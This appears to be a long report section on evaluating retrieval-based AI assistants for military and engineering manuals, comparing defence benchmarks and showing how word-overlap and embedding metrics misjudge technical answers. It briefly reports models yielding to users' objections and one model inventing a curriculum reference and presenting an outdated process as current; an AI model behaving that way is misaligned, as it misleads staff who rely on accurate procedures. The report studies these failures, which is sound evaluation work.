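The first three rows give F1 scores. The last three give the share of correct yes-or-no answers, where guessing would get about 0.5.

GPT-5-mini could hardly quote a rule from memory. GPT-4o could read and quote the rules, scoring 0.88 with the whole rulebook in its prompt, but its score fell to 0.19 with the simple search. A buyer who had seen only the 0.88 would have expected far too much of the simple system. The simple search compared embeddings, which works poorly when the question is little more than a rule number. The better search treats each page as an image, so it keeps the headings and numbering, and it raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.14 to 0.93.

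Two of the six tasks, naming parts and recognising them, barely test the use of documents. GPT-5-mini did almost as well on them without the rulebook because the picture was usually enough. Averaging all six tasks therefore understates how much the answers to rule questions depend on retrieval.

Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report an average score of 0.793 for their framework, but they calculated it using the best variant for each task. Users' questions don't come sorted by task, and a version that chose its method for each question averaged about 0.70.

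### What the main benchmarks test

Most defence benchmarks give the model no documents. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe MilBench, a set of multiple-choice tests from a US Army research centre. One test has 577 questions from officer courses. The other four have 10,000 items each and test language skills on military text, such as choosing a missing word or deciding whether one sentence follows another. Ruiz and Sell planned to test retrieval later.

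The mix of tests affects which model scores best. The centre's model, TRACLM-v3, averaged 69.2 per cent across the five Army tests and two general ones, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 8B at 63.1. But on the questions from officer courses, Llama scored 72.9 per cent and TRACLM-v3 69.9. A team that wanted answers about doctrine would have some reason to prefer Llama.

A different project, also called MilBench, is an oral examination. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four commercial models the examination that senior officers at the college take after their core courses. Faculty panels questioned the models by voice, without giving them the course materials, and all four passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, while ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.2 each averaged a B+. The eight examiners knew that they were grading AI systems, and some panels graded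 more harshly than others.

ChatGPT earned its B+ even though it described an outdated acquisition process as the current one and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Good marks for strategic thinking and communication can make up for such errors in an exam, but presenting an outdated process as current could be a critical error in a system that staff consult for the current procedure.

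*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when and how troops may use force) and military ethics. Three language models wrote multiple-choice questions from official texts, and the researchers kept 519 after checking them by hand. The tested models saw only the questions. The best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4 per cent, and 15 of the 20 models with published averages scored above 90. With 519 questions, a score near 95 per cent is uncertain by about two points either way, so the benchmark can hardly separate the leading models. Johns and colleagues caution that a high score shows competence on structured judgements, not readiness for autonomous use.

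*AttackSeqBench* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions built from 408 published reports on cyberattacks. Some questions ask which tactic or technique an attacker probably used at a given point, and others ask whether a particular step was likely. The models answered under three conditions. In the first, they had only the question. In the second, they also had an outline of the report with the part about the correct answer removed, so they had to infer the answer from the surrounding events. In the third, a search supplied related material on attackers' tactics and techniques.

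Retrieval lowered the score in 27 of the 36 comparisons (12 ready-made models on three tasks). To find out why, Ma and colleagues examined 100 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without retrieval and wrongly with it. In 59 cases the answer was wrong despite correct retrieved content, in 32 the model relied too heavily on the retrieved text, and in only 8 the text was irrelevant. Even a relevant passage that describes attack techniques in general can therefore lead to a wrong answer when the question is about one particular attack.

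| Benchmark | Format | What the model receives | What the score mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilBench (2024) | Multiple choice | Question only | Memory and language skills |
| MilBench (2026) | Oral examination | Question and follow-up questions | Memory and argument |
| ARMOR 2025 | Multiple choice | Question only | Memory of rules |
| SALUTE-Bench | Multiple choice and open answers | Question only, apart from one side experiment | Memory |
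| AttackSeqBench | Multiple choice and yes or no | Question only, partial outline, or retrieved background | Memory and inference |
| DesignQA | Quotations, lists, names, and yes or no | Question only, whole rulebook, or retrieved passages | Memory, reading or the whole system, depending on the run |

Only DesignQA tests whether a search can find the passage that contains the answer, and it uses one public document. None of the six benchmarks uses a private collection.

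### How SALUTE-Bench was made

SALUTE-Bench, released in September 2026, is the most thoroughly documented of the defence benchmarks. Park and colleagues set aside 1,200 passages, 150 for each of eight question types, four on doctrine and four on defence news. The language model Qwen3-30B used these passages to write 8,163 open-ended questions with reference answers. It then turned nearly all of them into multiple-choice questions with one correct option and three plausible wrong ones.

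GPT-5 filtered both sets by scoring each question from 1 to 5. Open-ended questions needed at least a 4 for validity, meaning that the question was clear and answerable from the passage, and that the passage directly supported the reference answer. This left 2,638 questions, about a third. Multiple-choice questions needed at least a 4 for both validity and difficulty. They scored low on difficulty if they asked for simple recall or if superficial clues, such as option length, gave the answer away. Only 973 passed, about 12 per cent.

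Five practitioners from a defence company then audited 400 of the remaining questions, 200 in each format, and passed all of them. They checked that each question suited the domain, was free of factual errors, was supported by the source, and was clear on its own. For multiple-choice questions, they also checked that exactly one option was correct and that the others were plausible.

The pass rule was lenient, however. A practitioner accepted any question that failed no more than one criterion, and a question passed if all five practitioners accepted it. A question with a factual error in its reference answer could therefore pass even if all five had noticed the error. Pass rates on the individual criteria ranged from 87 to 97.25 per cent, so the perfect result does not mean that the questions were free of faults. For a safety-critical test, factual accuracy and support in the source should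 both be compulsory, because a system may lose marks for a correct answer if the reference answer is wrong.

The main results come from models that answered without retrieval. Multiple-choice answers were scored by percentage correct. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated open answers for correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality, and the score is the average of these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

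| Model | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 71.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 49.5 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Salute-LLM | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 72.3 |

The first six are general models of about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that are adjusted in training). Salute-LLM is Park and colleagues' own model of the same size, which they trained further on defence material. They kept the benchmark's source passages out of that training, but they also trained the model on about 255,000 questions and answers produced by the same process as the benchmark. Some of its lead on open answers may therefore come from familiarity with the style of the reference answers.

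Tests of memory can also penalise behaviour that a document-grounded system needs. One question asked why Secretary Hegseth thinks a "blemish-free record" harms military effectiveness. Llama-3.1-8B lost marks for declining to answer, which Park and colleagues describe as a failure to engage with the question. But declining was reasonable because the model had no document to consult, and it would have been the right response from a RAG system whose search had found nothing on the subject.

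Park and colleagues ran one side experiment with retrieval, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 55.2 to 60.4 on open answers and from 77.3 to 80.9 on multiple choice. They left the passages the questions were based on out of the search index so that the model couldn't simply look up the answers. This made the comparison with Salute-LLM fair, since it had not seen those passages either. But a real system is supposed to find the passage with the answer, so the experiment shows how much related documents help when that passage is missing. It doesn't show that training on defence material generally works better than retrieval.

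### Multiple choice against open answers

Among the six general models of about 8 billion parameters, Tulu-3-8B came last on multiple choice but first on open answers, so a team that screened these models by multiple choice would have dropped the one that wrote the best open answers. Ministral-3-8B came first on multiple choice but fifth on open answers. Excluding Llama, the other five models rank in exactly opposite order on the two formats.

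The format may not explain the whole reversal, because the two sets contain different questions. The multiple-choice questions passed an extra difficulty filter, and two thirds of them are about doctrine, compared with 56 per cent of the open-ended ones. The open-answer ranking also depends on the automatic judge. Two evaluators with defence experience scored a sample of answers and ranked three models in the same order as the judge, but neither Tulu nor Ministral was among the three. To isolate the effect of format, a tester would have to ask the same questions in both formats and have experts mark the open answers.

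There are still good reasons to expect a difference. In multiple choice, a model only has to select the right answer, and the options can reveal which one it is. One published ARMOR question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. Of the two wrong options, one forbids the attack because any civilian casualties are unacceptable, and the other permits it without restriction. The correct option is the longest and the only one that weighs the harm against the military advantage, so a test-taker could choose it without knowing the law of war.

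A model's score on yes-or-no questions can also depend heavily on the proportion whose correct answer is yes. In AttackSeqBench, GPT-4o, working without documents, was right on 95 per cent of the questions whose answer was yes but only 44 per cent of those whose answer was no. A model with the same bias towards yes would be dangerous in a bridge office, where a planner might ask whether a 15-tonne lorry may cross.

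Staff who consult a manual need a full answer with its conditions. Open questions test this better than multiple-choice questions do, although the answers are harder to mark. The War College's oral examination also tested what happens when a user objects. Claude agreed at once when challenged on a planning error, and the faculty noted that all the models tended to yield instead of defending a position. Yielding is useful when the user is right, but it can turn a correct answer into a critical error if the user insists on an outdated load limit. A test with one question and one answer can't detect this.

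### Leaked questions and closed tests

Public benchmark questions can end up in the training data of new models, a problem known as test-data leakage. A model trained on the answers scores higher without being more capable. Leakage also hides search failures in tests of RAG systems, because the model can answer correctly from memory even when the search returns the wrong passage.

Running the test without the documents first is a simple way to check whether a model already knows the answers. GPT-5-mini scored 0.05 for quoting rules without the rulebook, which is good evidence that it had not memorised them. If a model does well without the documents, a high score with them is weak evidence that the search works well.

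Ruiz and Sell kept the MilBench questions closed. They point out that even testing a commercial model could expose the questions, since the supplier might store them. However, some of the officer-course questions came from online study guides and may already have been in training data.

Keeping benchmarks secret also makes it harder for other researchers to use them and repeat results. Park and colleagues found no other defence benchmark that they could use and that others could repeat. MilBench was closed, another was open only to eligible government or allied personnel, and two more had no complete public release. The evidence for Salute-LLM's defence knowledge therefore comes entirely from a benchmark that its own developers built. One compromise would be to publish the method and a sample of the questions, keep the remaining questions private, and replace them from time to time.

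### The case for public benchmarks

Public benchmarks make results comparable. Because DesignQA's questions and scoring rules were available, Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues could compare a new model and a new search method with the earlier results. If two suppliers each report 95 per cent on their own tests, their scores can't be compared in this way.

Public benchmarks can also narrow a long list of candidates with little effort. The 2024 MilBench needs only one short prediction from the model for each question, and no expert has to read the answers. A team with twenty candidate models could use it to drop those that lack basic military vocabulary. The team should set a low passing score, since Tulu's results show how easily a multiple-choice test can eliminate a good model. Similar caution applies to public leaderboards for embedding models, because their rankings may not hold for an organisation's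 own documents.

Published methods also let outsiders find faults. Park and colleagues published the SALUTE audit's pass rule and the pass rates on each criterion, so readers can see that the audit was lenient. A supplier who reported only that experts had approved all 400 questions would have given a much better impression.

Defence has few benchmarks. According to *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, benchmark studies of language models in a large preprint repository grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. The figure comes from a simple search, so it is approximate. CSIS proposes a shared repository of benchmarks based on military tasks.

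CSIS also calls for uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, as O'Brien's user tests do. Their results can reverse a decision based on benchmark scores. For example, even an accurate system may add little for staff who already find the right clause in two minutes and rarely misread it. A less accurate system that displays its sources may help more if staff spend an hour searching and often give up.

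### Whether stronger models make domain tests unnecessary

Many of these results come from older models, and newer ones have better recall and reasoning. Tests of public military or engineering knowledge may soon stop helping buyers choose between models, because every candidate will score near the top. Most of the models in ARMOR already scored above 90 per cent, and GPT-5 reached 92.2 on SALUTE's multiple-choice questions.

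A stronger model can help less when the search returns the wrong text. In DesignQA, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini raised the score by an average of 19.8 per cent per task with the better search, but by only 1.9 per cent with the simple one. With the simple search, GPT-5-mini was slightly worse than GPT-4o at quoting rules. The comparison covers one pair of models, and each configuration had a single run, so the exact percentages would probably change in a repeat.

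A model that accepts long prompts can read a whole document without searching it first. The Formula SAE rulebook has about 70,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-4o did well with all of it in the prompt, though this can cost up to 25 times as much as retrieval. That may be worth the cost for a single manual. But the publications that Park and colleagues collected total 126 million tokens, about 1,800 times the length of the rulebook, so a system that uses them still has to select what the model reads. A capable model might notice that its first search failed and try again with other words. This could prevent many errors, but the number depends on the collection, so it has to be measured on each one.

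No model can have learned the bridge's new 12-tonne limit from an unpublished inspection report. An evaluator needs test questions written from the owner's files to find out whether the planner will receive that figure.

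## Why word-overlap scores misjudge technical answers

An organisation with its own test questions and reference answers still needs a way to score the system's replies. The easiest way is to use a word-overlap metric such as BLEU or ROUGE. However, a team at IBM published BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) in 2002 to score machine translation, and Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to score automatic summaries. Developers mostly used them to compare whole systems over many texts, but someone testing an assistant for manuals also needs to know whether each answer is right.

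### How the scores are calculated

BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs there, so repeating a word does not help. With $c$ words in the answer and $r$ in the reference,

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c<r.\end{cases}$$

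BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, an answer could get a perfect score by repeating only a short piece of the reference.

ROUGE-1 counts single words. If the answer and the reference share $m$ words, precision is $m/c$, recall is $m/r$, and F1 combines them:

$$\text{ROUGE-1 F1}=\frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with $\ell$, the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Its usual form is $2\ell/(c+r)$.

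### Small changes that reverse an answer

The rule about reconnaissance teams can be written as a 12-word reference answer: "After enemy contact during reconnaissance, the team must return to the RP". A system that confuses the release point (RP) with the objective rally point (ORP) gives the same sentence with "ORP" at the end. Eleven of the 12 words match, so ROUGE-1 is 22/24, or 0.92. BLEU uses the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words. Only the last sequence of each length contains the error, so the shares are 11/12, 10/11, 9/10 and 8/9. Their product is 2/3, and the two answers are the same length, so there is no length penalty and BLEU is the fourth root of 2/3, or 0.90.

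Another system answers "Go back to the release point". This is correct but shares only "to" and "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 4/18, or 0.22. No three-word sequence matches, so $p_3$ is zero, which makes the BLEU score zero. Some versions of BLEU avoid this by smoothing the counts. For example, adding one to the counts for sequences of two or more words gives the right answer 0.10 and the wrong one 0.91.

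| Answer | Verdict | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After enemy contact during reconnaissance, the team must return to the ORP | Wrong | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The team must return to the RP | Right | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| After enemy contact during reconnaissance, the team must take action | Says nothing useful | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Go back to the release point | Right | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

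Any pass mark low enough to accept both right answers also accepts the wrong one. The short answer in the second row uses only words from the reference, in the right order, but BLEU halves its score because it is short. The empty answer gets a higher BLEU score than the short one because it copies most of the question.

Units cause the same trouble. Suppose the reference is "Lorries must cross the bridge at no more than 10 km/h" and the system writes the same sentence with "10 mph", which is 16 km/h. If "km/h" counts as one word, ROUGE-1 is 0.91 and BLEU is 0.89.

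Dropping a "not" can lower the score even less. If the reference is "Lorries over 12 tonnes may not cross the bridge", the answer "Lorries over 12 tonnes may cross the bridge" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.94 because every word in it is in the reference. BLEU falls further, to 0.61, because the missing word breaks up several longer word sequences. But the correct answer "The bridge is closed to lorries heavier than 12 tonnes" gets 0.53 on ROUGE-1 and zero on BLEU, so both metrics give a higher score to the answer that wrongly allows heavy lorries onto the bridge.

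BLEU and ROUGE give "RP" no more weight than "the", but in doctrine and engineering codes a single abbreviation, unit or "not" often determines whether an answer is safe. Writing several reference answers for each question, which BLEU allows, would not fix this. It would raise the score of "Go back to the release point" if a test writer had thought of that phrase, but the answer with "ORP" would still match 11 words of the original reference.

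Length is a further problem in RAG systems. Gao and colleagues had GPT-5 look for faults in 1,500 answers to their synthetic questions, and it labelled 71 per cent as more specific than the reference. The references came from single chunks, whereas the system had ten to draw on and wrote more. In the reconnaissance case, under the Army circular, the team also returns to the release point when it has gathered its information, reached its limit of advance or run out of time. An answer that lists all four conditions may help a new officer more, but the extra words lower its precision.

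Gao and colleagues reject BLEU and ROUGE, without testing them, because the metrics penalise correct rewording and reward shared keywords. Other research has found that BLEU is a poor guide to single sentences even in translation, the task it was made for. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics with expert ratings of German and English translations from two yearly competitions. BLEU's Kendall correlation with the experts was between 0.01 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the two order every pair of translations alike and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.12, BLEU orders about 56 of 100 pairs as the experts do, where guessing would get 50.

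### A test against experts in IT operations

The most direct evidence on technical answers comes from IT operations, the work of keeping networks, databases and cloud services running. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2025) built *OpsEval*, a benchmark of 9,070 questions, with the help of eleven companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. To compare metrics, they had nine language models answer 200 open-ended questions in English about network operations. The models worked without documents, but scoring them poses the same problem as scoring a RAG system, because each answer has to be compared with a reference.

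Experts scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. They saw the question, a detailed reference answer and its key points, and rated each answer from 0 to 3 on fluency, accuracy and evidence. Fluency covered the language and whether the answer did what the question asked. Accuracy covered correctness and the key points. Evidence covered whether the answer supported its claims well enough. The published averages use a larger scale, and the experts' total is the sum of the three scores.

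| Model | Experts' total | FAE-Score | RAGAS | BLEU (%) | ROUGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 26.88 | 23.65 | 9.23 | 6.78 | 12.26 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 26.44 | 24.60 | 8.23 | 3.43 | 4.98 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 26.02 | 25.48 | 6.04 | 4.20 | 7.74 |
| Baichuan-13B-Chat | 23.13 | 22.53 | 7.93 | 0.35 | 4.76 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | 22.24 | 18.75 | 5.32 | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 18.67 | 17.67 | 5.32 | 5.07 | 9.71 |
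| Qwen-7B-Chat | 18.47 | 20.62 | 4.92 | 4.33 | 11.82 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | 17.88 | 16.90 | 7.34 | 0.24 | 9.19 |
| InternLM-7B | 15.77 | 14.74 | 6.21 | 0.54 | 13.27 |

RAGAS is a widely used set of scores that rely on language models, and FAE-Score is Liu and colleagues' own metric. InternLM-7B, which the experts rated worst, got the highest ROUGE score. The experts ranked LLaMA-2-13B second, but it came seventh on ROUGE. Liu and colleagues attribute such reversals to wording, because a weak model can produce the expected keywords while a strong one phrases a good answer differently. They also warn that a model can raise its score by repeating phrases from the question.

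The correlations below are across the nine models. Their 95 per cent intervals come from the usual approximation for a correlation, not from the paper.

| Metric | Correlation with experts' total | 95 per cent interval | Correlation with experts' accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | −0.45 | −0.86 to 0.31 | −0.41 |
| BLEU | 0.47 | −0.28 to 0.86 | 0.55 |
| RAGAS | 0.57 | −0.15 to 0.90 | 0.51 |
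| FAE-Score | 0.92 | 0.65 to 0.98 | 0.82 |

The 200 questions yield only nine data points for these correlations, one per model, which is too few to show that ROUGE is really worse than useless or that BLEU is worse than RAGAS. BLEU's correlation of 0.47 also depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, which came first with both BLEU and the experts, and drops to 0.27 without it. FAE-Score's correlation is steadier, staying at 0.88 or above whichever model is removed.

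The paper's introduction gives correlations of 0.67 for BLEU and −0.40 for ROUGE, which don't match its results table. Recalculating from the published averages reproduces the table, so the introduction is probably out of date. For two models, InternLM-7B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B, the three expert scores do not add up to the printed total. Correcting the totals changes the correlations only slightly, to 0.45 for BLEU and 0.91 for FAE-Score.

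### How FAE-Score works

FAE-Score gives a separate score for each of the three qualities the experts judged. For fluency, the language model Qwen2-72B rates the answer against a written scale covering grammar, coherence, clarity, style and completeness.

For accuracy, a program extracts keywords from the answer and from the reference, and a judge model decides which ones match. Precision $P$ is the matched share of the answer's keywords, recall $R$ is the matched share of the reference's keywords, and the score is

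$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

This solves part of the release-point problem. The judge can match "release point" to "RP" and "go back" to "return", and "the" no longer counts. But the keywords still have equal weight. If the keywords are "enemy contact", "return" and "RP", the answer that sends the team to the ORP matches two of the three and scores 0.67. The keyword list may also omit "not", in which case the answer that lets heavy lorries cross could get full marks.

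To score evidence, FAE-Score retrieves documents similar to the question and divides the number of words they share with the answer by the number of words in the documents. This is a ROUGE recall, so Liu and colleagues' replacement for ROUGE still partly relies on it. FAE-Score compares the answer with source documents instead of a reference answer, but some of ROUGE's weaknesses remain. Adding words to an answer can raise its score but never lower it, and copying from the documents can raise it too. If the search returned the bridge's 2019 inspection report, an answer would earn credit for copying the old 20-tonne limit. The measure is also rough for individual models. For example, experts gave Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B 8.34 for evidence, while FAE-Score gave it 4.63.

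FAE-Score's correlation of 0.92 is therefore less useful for judging safety than it looks. It is a correlation with a total score in which fluency counts as much as accuracy. For accuracy alone, the correlation is 0.82, with an interval from about 0.33 to 0.96. The 0.92 is also based on the average scores of nine models of very different quality, mostly from 2023. Stronger models of more similar quality would be harder to rank. A metric can also rank models well by their averages while missing the few answers that give a wrong destination or load limit. Measuring how often that happened would require the experts' scores for each answer, which the published correlations do not provide.

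### Comparing meanings instead of words

Embedding models offer a way round the problem of synonyms. The simplest method takes the cosine between the whole answer and the whole reference, as a search does with a question and a chunk. BERTScore works word by word. A language model gives every word a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, and each word is then paired with the most similar word in the other text. If $\mathbf{a}_j$ stands for the words of the answer and $\mathbf{r}_i$ for those of the reference,

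$$P=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j}\max_i\cos(\mathbf{a}_j,\mathbf{r}_i),\qquad R=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i}\max_j\cos(\mathbf{a}_j,\mathbf{r}_i),$$

and BERTScore's F1 combines them as before. "Go back" can now earn credit for resembling "return".

Unfortunately, scores rise for right answers without falling correspondingly for wrong ones. Suppose that 11 of the 12 words in the ORP answer have near-perfect matches in the reference and that "ORP" has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest match. The score is then 11.6/12, or 0.97. Even if "ORP" resembled nothing in the reference, the score would be 0.92, the same as ROUGE-1. In practice the changed word also slightly alters its neighbours' similarities, but the error still has little effect on the average.

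Changed figures are hard to detect for a related reason. Embedding models learn from the words that surround each word, and "12" and "20" appear in similar sentences. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026), a study of text recognition errors, cites two earlier papers for the finding that BERTScore reacts weakly to small errors in closely worded texts, including a changed figure. The formula suggests that BERTScore would also react weakly to a dropped "not", because every word in the answer would still have a match and only one word in the reference would lose its match.

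Gao and colleagues tested the simpler method, cosine similarity, on 500 pairs of everyday sentences. Scores from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, then the top-ranked model for this kind of task, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of similarity, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini prompted as a judge. But similarity is the wrong target for technical answers, because two sentences can be similar and still disagree on a critical fact. In one pair of headlines from the same collection, one reports eight rockets landing in southern Israel and the other reports ten. People rated the pair's similarity at 0.7 out of 1, which is reasonable, but a bridge engineer would not give that much credit to an answer with the wrong load limit.

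Developers have nonetheless moved from ROUGE to BERTScore for technical assistants. In *HPC-LLM*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) describe a RAG assistant for supercomputer users, who need the right commands to submit jobs and request processors. They consider ROUGE poorly suited to questions about commands and use BERTScore as their main measure of quality. Their overall score also gives some weight to the answer's similarity to the user's question, the number of technical terms in the answer, and ROUGE. If the vocabulary has 50 terms, an answer that uses any three gets full marks for terminology.

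Half of the positive weight in that overall score goes to similarity to the question and use of terminology, neither of which is checked against a reference answer. A fluent reply full of scheduler jargon could score well even if its command requests 16 megabytes of memory for a job that needs 16 gigabytes. Running the command on a test machine would show whether it works, which BERTScore cannot do. Shahin and Alsmadi acknowledge that the field lacks public benchmarks with validated answers and tests that run the commands.

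### Where cheap scores are good enough

Metrics that need little compute agree much better with those that need more when the right answer is a short fact. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested five measures on 3,600 questions from each of three public collections of factual questions. One was exact match, which here meant that the reference answer appeared somewhere in the system's answer, and another was GPT-4o as an LLM judge. The other three used small models, two to measure similarity and one to estimate whether the reference implies the answer. Correlations between the measures ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. Exact match correlated more strongly with the LLM judge than with the two similarity measures.

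This supports simple scoring for questions such as which release fixes a flaw. It is not evidence for using BLEU and ROUGE, which were not among the five metrics, and a correlation of 0.61 still allows many disagreements about individual answers.

Reproducibility is another advantage. Anyone with the same answers, references and settings gets the same BLEU score, even years later, whereas a supplier can change or withdraw the model behind an LLM judge. The calculation runs on a laptop inside an air-gapped network and costs almost nothing. Evaluators do have to record the settings, as the jump from 0 to 0.10 with smoothing shows.

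A simple error count can also be a fair guide to overall quality. Nguyen and Zang compared the standard error rate for text recognition, which counts wrong characters, with a version that weights each error by how badly it misleads a reader. For whole transcriptions, the plain count matched readers' ratings at least as well as the weighted version, as long as the plain count ignored case, spacing and punctuation. Its correlations with the ratings were 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese.

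The weighting mattered when the aim was to find the worst errors. Checking the tenth of errors with the highest weights caught 81 to 92 per cent of the damage in the tenth that readers considered worst. Using the plain error rate, which treats all errors in a line alike, caught 29 to 55 per cent. Question answering is a different task, but there too it seems sensible to measure overall quality and look for serious errors in different ways. An overlap score might show that an update has made a system worse in general, but evaluators should not use it to decide whether the system is safe.

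Exact match is often better than any similarity measure for scoring commands, identifiers and values because it gives no partial credit for near misses. Versions 2.4.1 and 2.4.10 of a program are different releases, and a CVE number with one wrong digit identifies a different vulnerability. Word overlap suits tasks that require quoting a text word for word, such as the rule quotations in DesignQA, but even there an answer that omits a "not" can score high.

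Exact match can pass wrong answers. If the program only checks whether the reference string occurs in the answer, "ORP" passes because it contains "RP", and "112 tonnes" passes because it contains "12 tonnes". Matching whole words prevents both mistakes, but "the limit is 20 tonnes, not 12 tonnes" still passes.

Word-overlap scores can just as easily mark correct answers wrong, since "12 t", "twelve tonnes" and "12,000 kg" are all correct but share no words. It is safer for the test to require the value and its unit in a separate field, convert the units and then compare the numbers. Conditions and any other compulsory units need their own fields. The prose around the fields still needs checking, because a system can fill in "12 tonnes" correctly and then advise the driver to cross with 15 tonnes.

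Overlap scores can also save experts time if they aren't used as grades. When an answer shares 90% of its words with the reference, the remaining differences are either harmless or errors that are easy to overlook. A program can find these answers and print only the words that differ, such as "RP" and "ORP" or "km/h" and "mph", which an expert can then judge in a few seconds.

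## Building test questions from the domain's own documents

All of these scoring methods compare an answer with a reference, so an organisation first needs questions about its own documents and reference answers it can trust. Experts can write the questions and answers, staff can supply questions from their work, or a language model can generate both from the documents. The choice matters because the same system can do well on one set of questions and badly on another.

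### Experts, users and language models

Questions written by experts take the most work. For *COVID-QA*, Möller, Reina and colleagues (2020) recruited 15 volunteers with at least a master's degree in biomedical sciences, who marked answers in 147 scientific articles and wrote a question for each answer. A physician then checked all 2,019 question-answer pairs. Writing questions from marked answers biases the test set, because every question has an answer in its source document and writers tend to borrow the document's terms.

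Non-specialists are much cheaper. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) used a contractor whose staff invented about 18,000 documents and wrote five questions on each. The contractor paid 220 rupees per document for the questions, answers and quality control, or about half a US dollar per question. The workers were students or graduates, who can find a fact in an invented news story but probably wouldn't notice if someone confused a release point with a rally point.

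Real users ask different questions from those a model generates from documents. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, asked students at a Warsaw faculty what they had recently needed to find out about their studies, and 89 students supplied 322 questions. Google's NotebookLM generated another 1,851 from the faculty's web pages and PDF files. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. A quarter of the students' usable questions were about one page, the academic calendar, but the generated set had no questions in that category.

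The search put the right page in its top five for 82 to 90 per cent of the generated questions, depending on the set-up, but for only 53 to 55 per cent of the students' questions. The set-up that did best on the generated questions combined keywords with embeddings. It found the right page for 87 of the students' 165 questions, while the same software with embeddings alone found it for 90. The combined search also took eight times as long as the fastest set-up. More generated questions would not have exposed the problem. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the combined search never scored below 82 per cent.

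User questions can also produce misleading test results. Returning the five most requested pages every time would have scored 54.5 per cent on the students' questions, as much as the best search. Nearly half of the 322 questions had no single fixed page that answered them, often because they needed live or personal information. A survey also captures what people remember wanting to know, which may differ from what they would type into an assistant.

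Logs avoid that problem, but they exist only once a system is in use. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) uses questions from the logs of two assistants at Pega, a software company. For one assistant, an expert kept only the relevant and sensible questions and corrected the assistant's answers to make reference answers. This saves expert time, but the filtering removes some of the muddled questions that cause trouble in practice. The corrected answers may also keep the assistant's wording, which would favour similar systems.

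*FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took programmers' questions from the forum Stack Overflow. These averaged 350 to 500 tokens, so real questions are not always short. The paper dropped 11.8 per cent of them on average because no document in the collection helped to answer them, and then another 34.2 per cent because the documents left at least one necessary fact unsupported. This filtering produced a clean test but removed the questions on which a system should abstain.

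Whether generated questions are good enough depends on the decision they are used for. Van Elburg and colleagues compared generated and human questions on four collections. When they varied the number of passages the search returned, both kinds of question ranked the four settings similarly. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.84 with BLEU and 0.67 with ROUGE. A correlation of 0.67 corresponds to one of the six pairs of settings being in a different order. When they changed the language model instead, the rankings often disagreed and sometimes reversed. All the systems also did better on the generated questions, so an error rate measured on them is probably too low. The Warsaw result suggests caution even about search settings, at least when choosing between search methods.

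### How RAGalyst writes and filters questions

RAGalyst first picks a random chunk of up to 800 tokens. One language model, prompted to act as a user, writes a question answerable from the chunk, and the program checks that the question is specific and unambiguous. A second model, prompted to act as a subject expert, writes the reference answer from the same chunk.

The program then applies three filters to each item. The first tests answerability, with an LLM judge giving a 1 if the chunk contains everything needed to answer the question without assumptions or outside knowledge, and a 0 otherwise. The second checks that the answer is faithful to the chunk. The third tests relevance, using a model that reads the answer, guesses which questions it might answer, and compares their embeddings with that of the real question. The program discards any item that falls below the thresholds, which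 the evaluator can adjust.

RAGAS, the set of scores from the OpsEval comparison, can also generate questions. It uses a single prompt to write both the question and the answer, and it filters less. Gao and colleagues ran both programs on the same documents.

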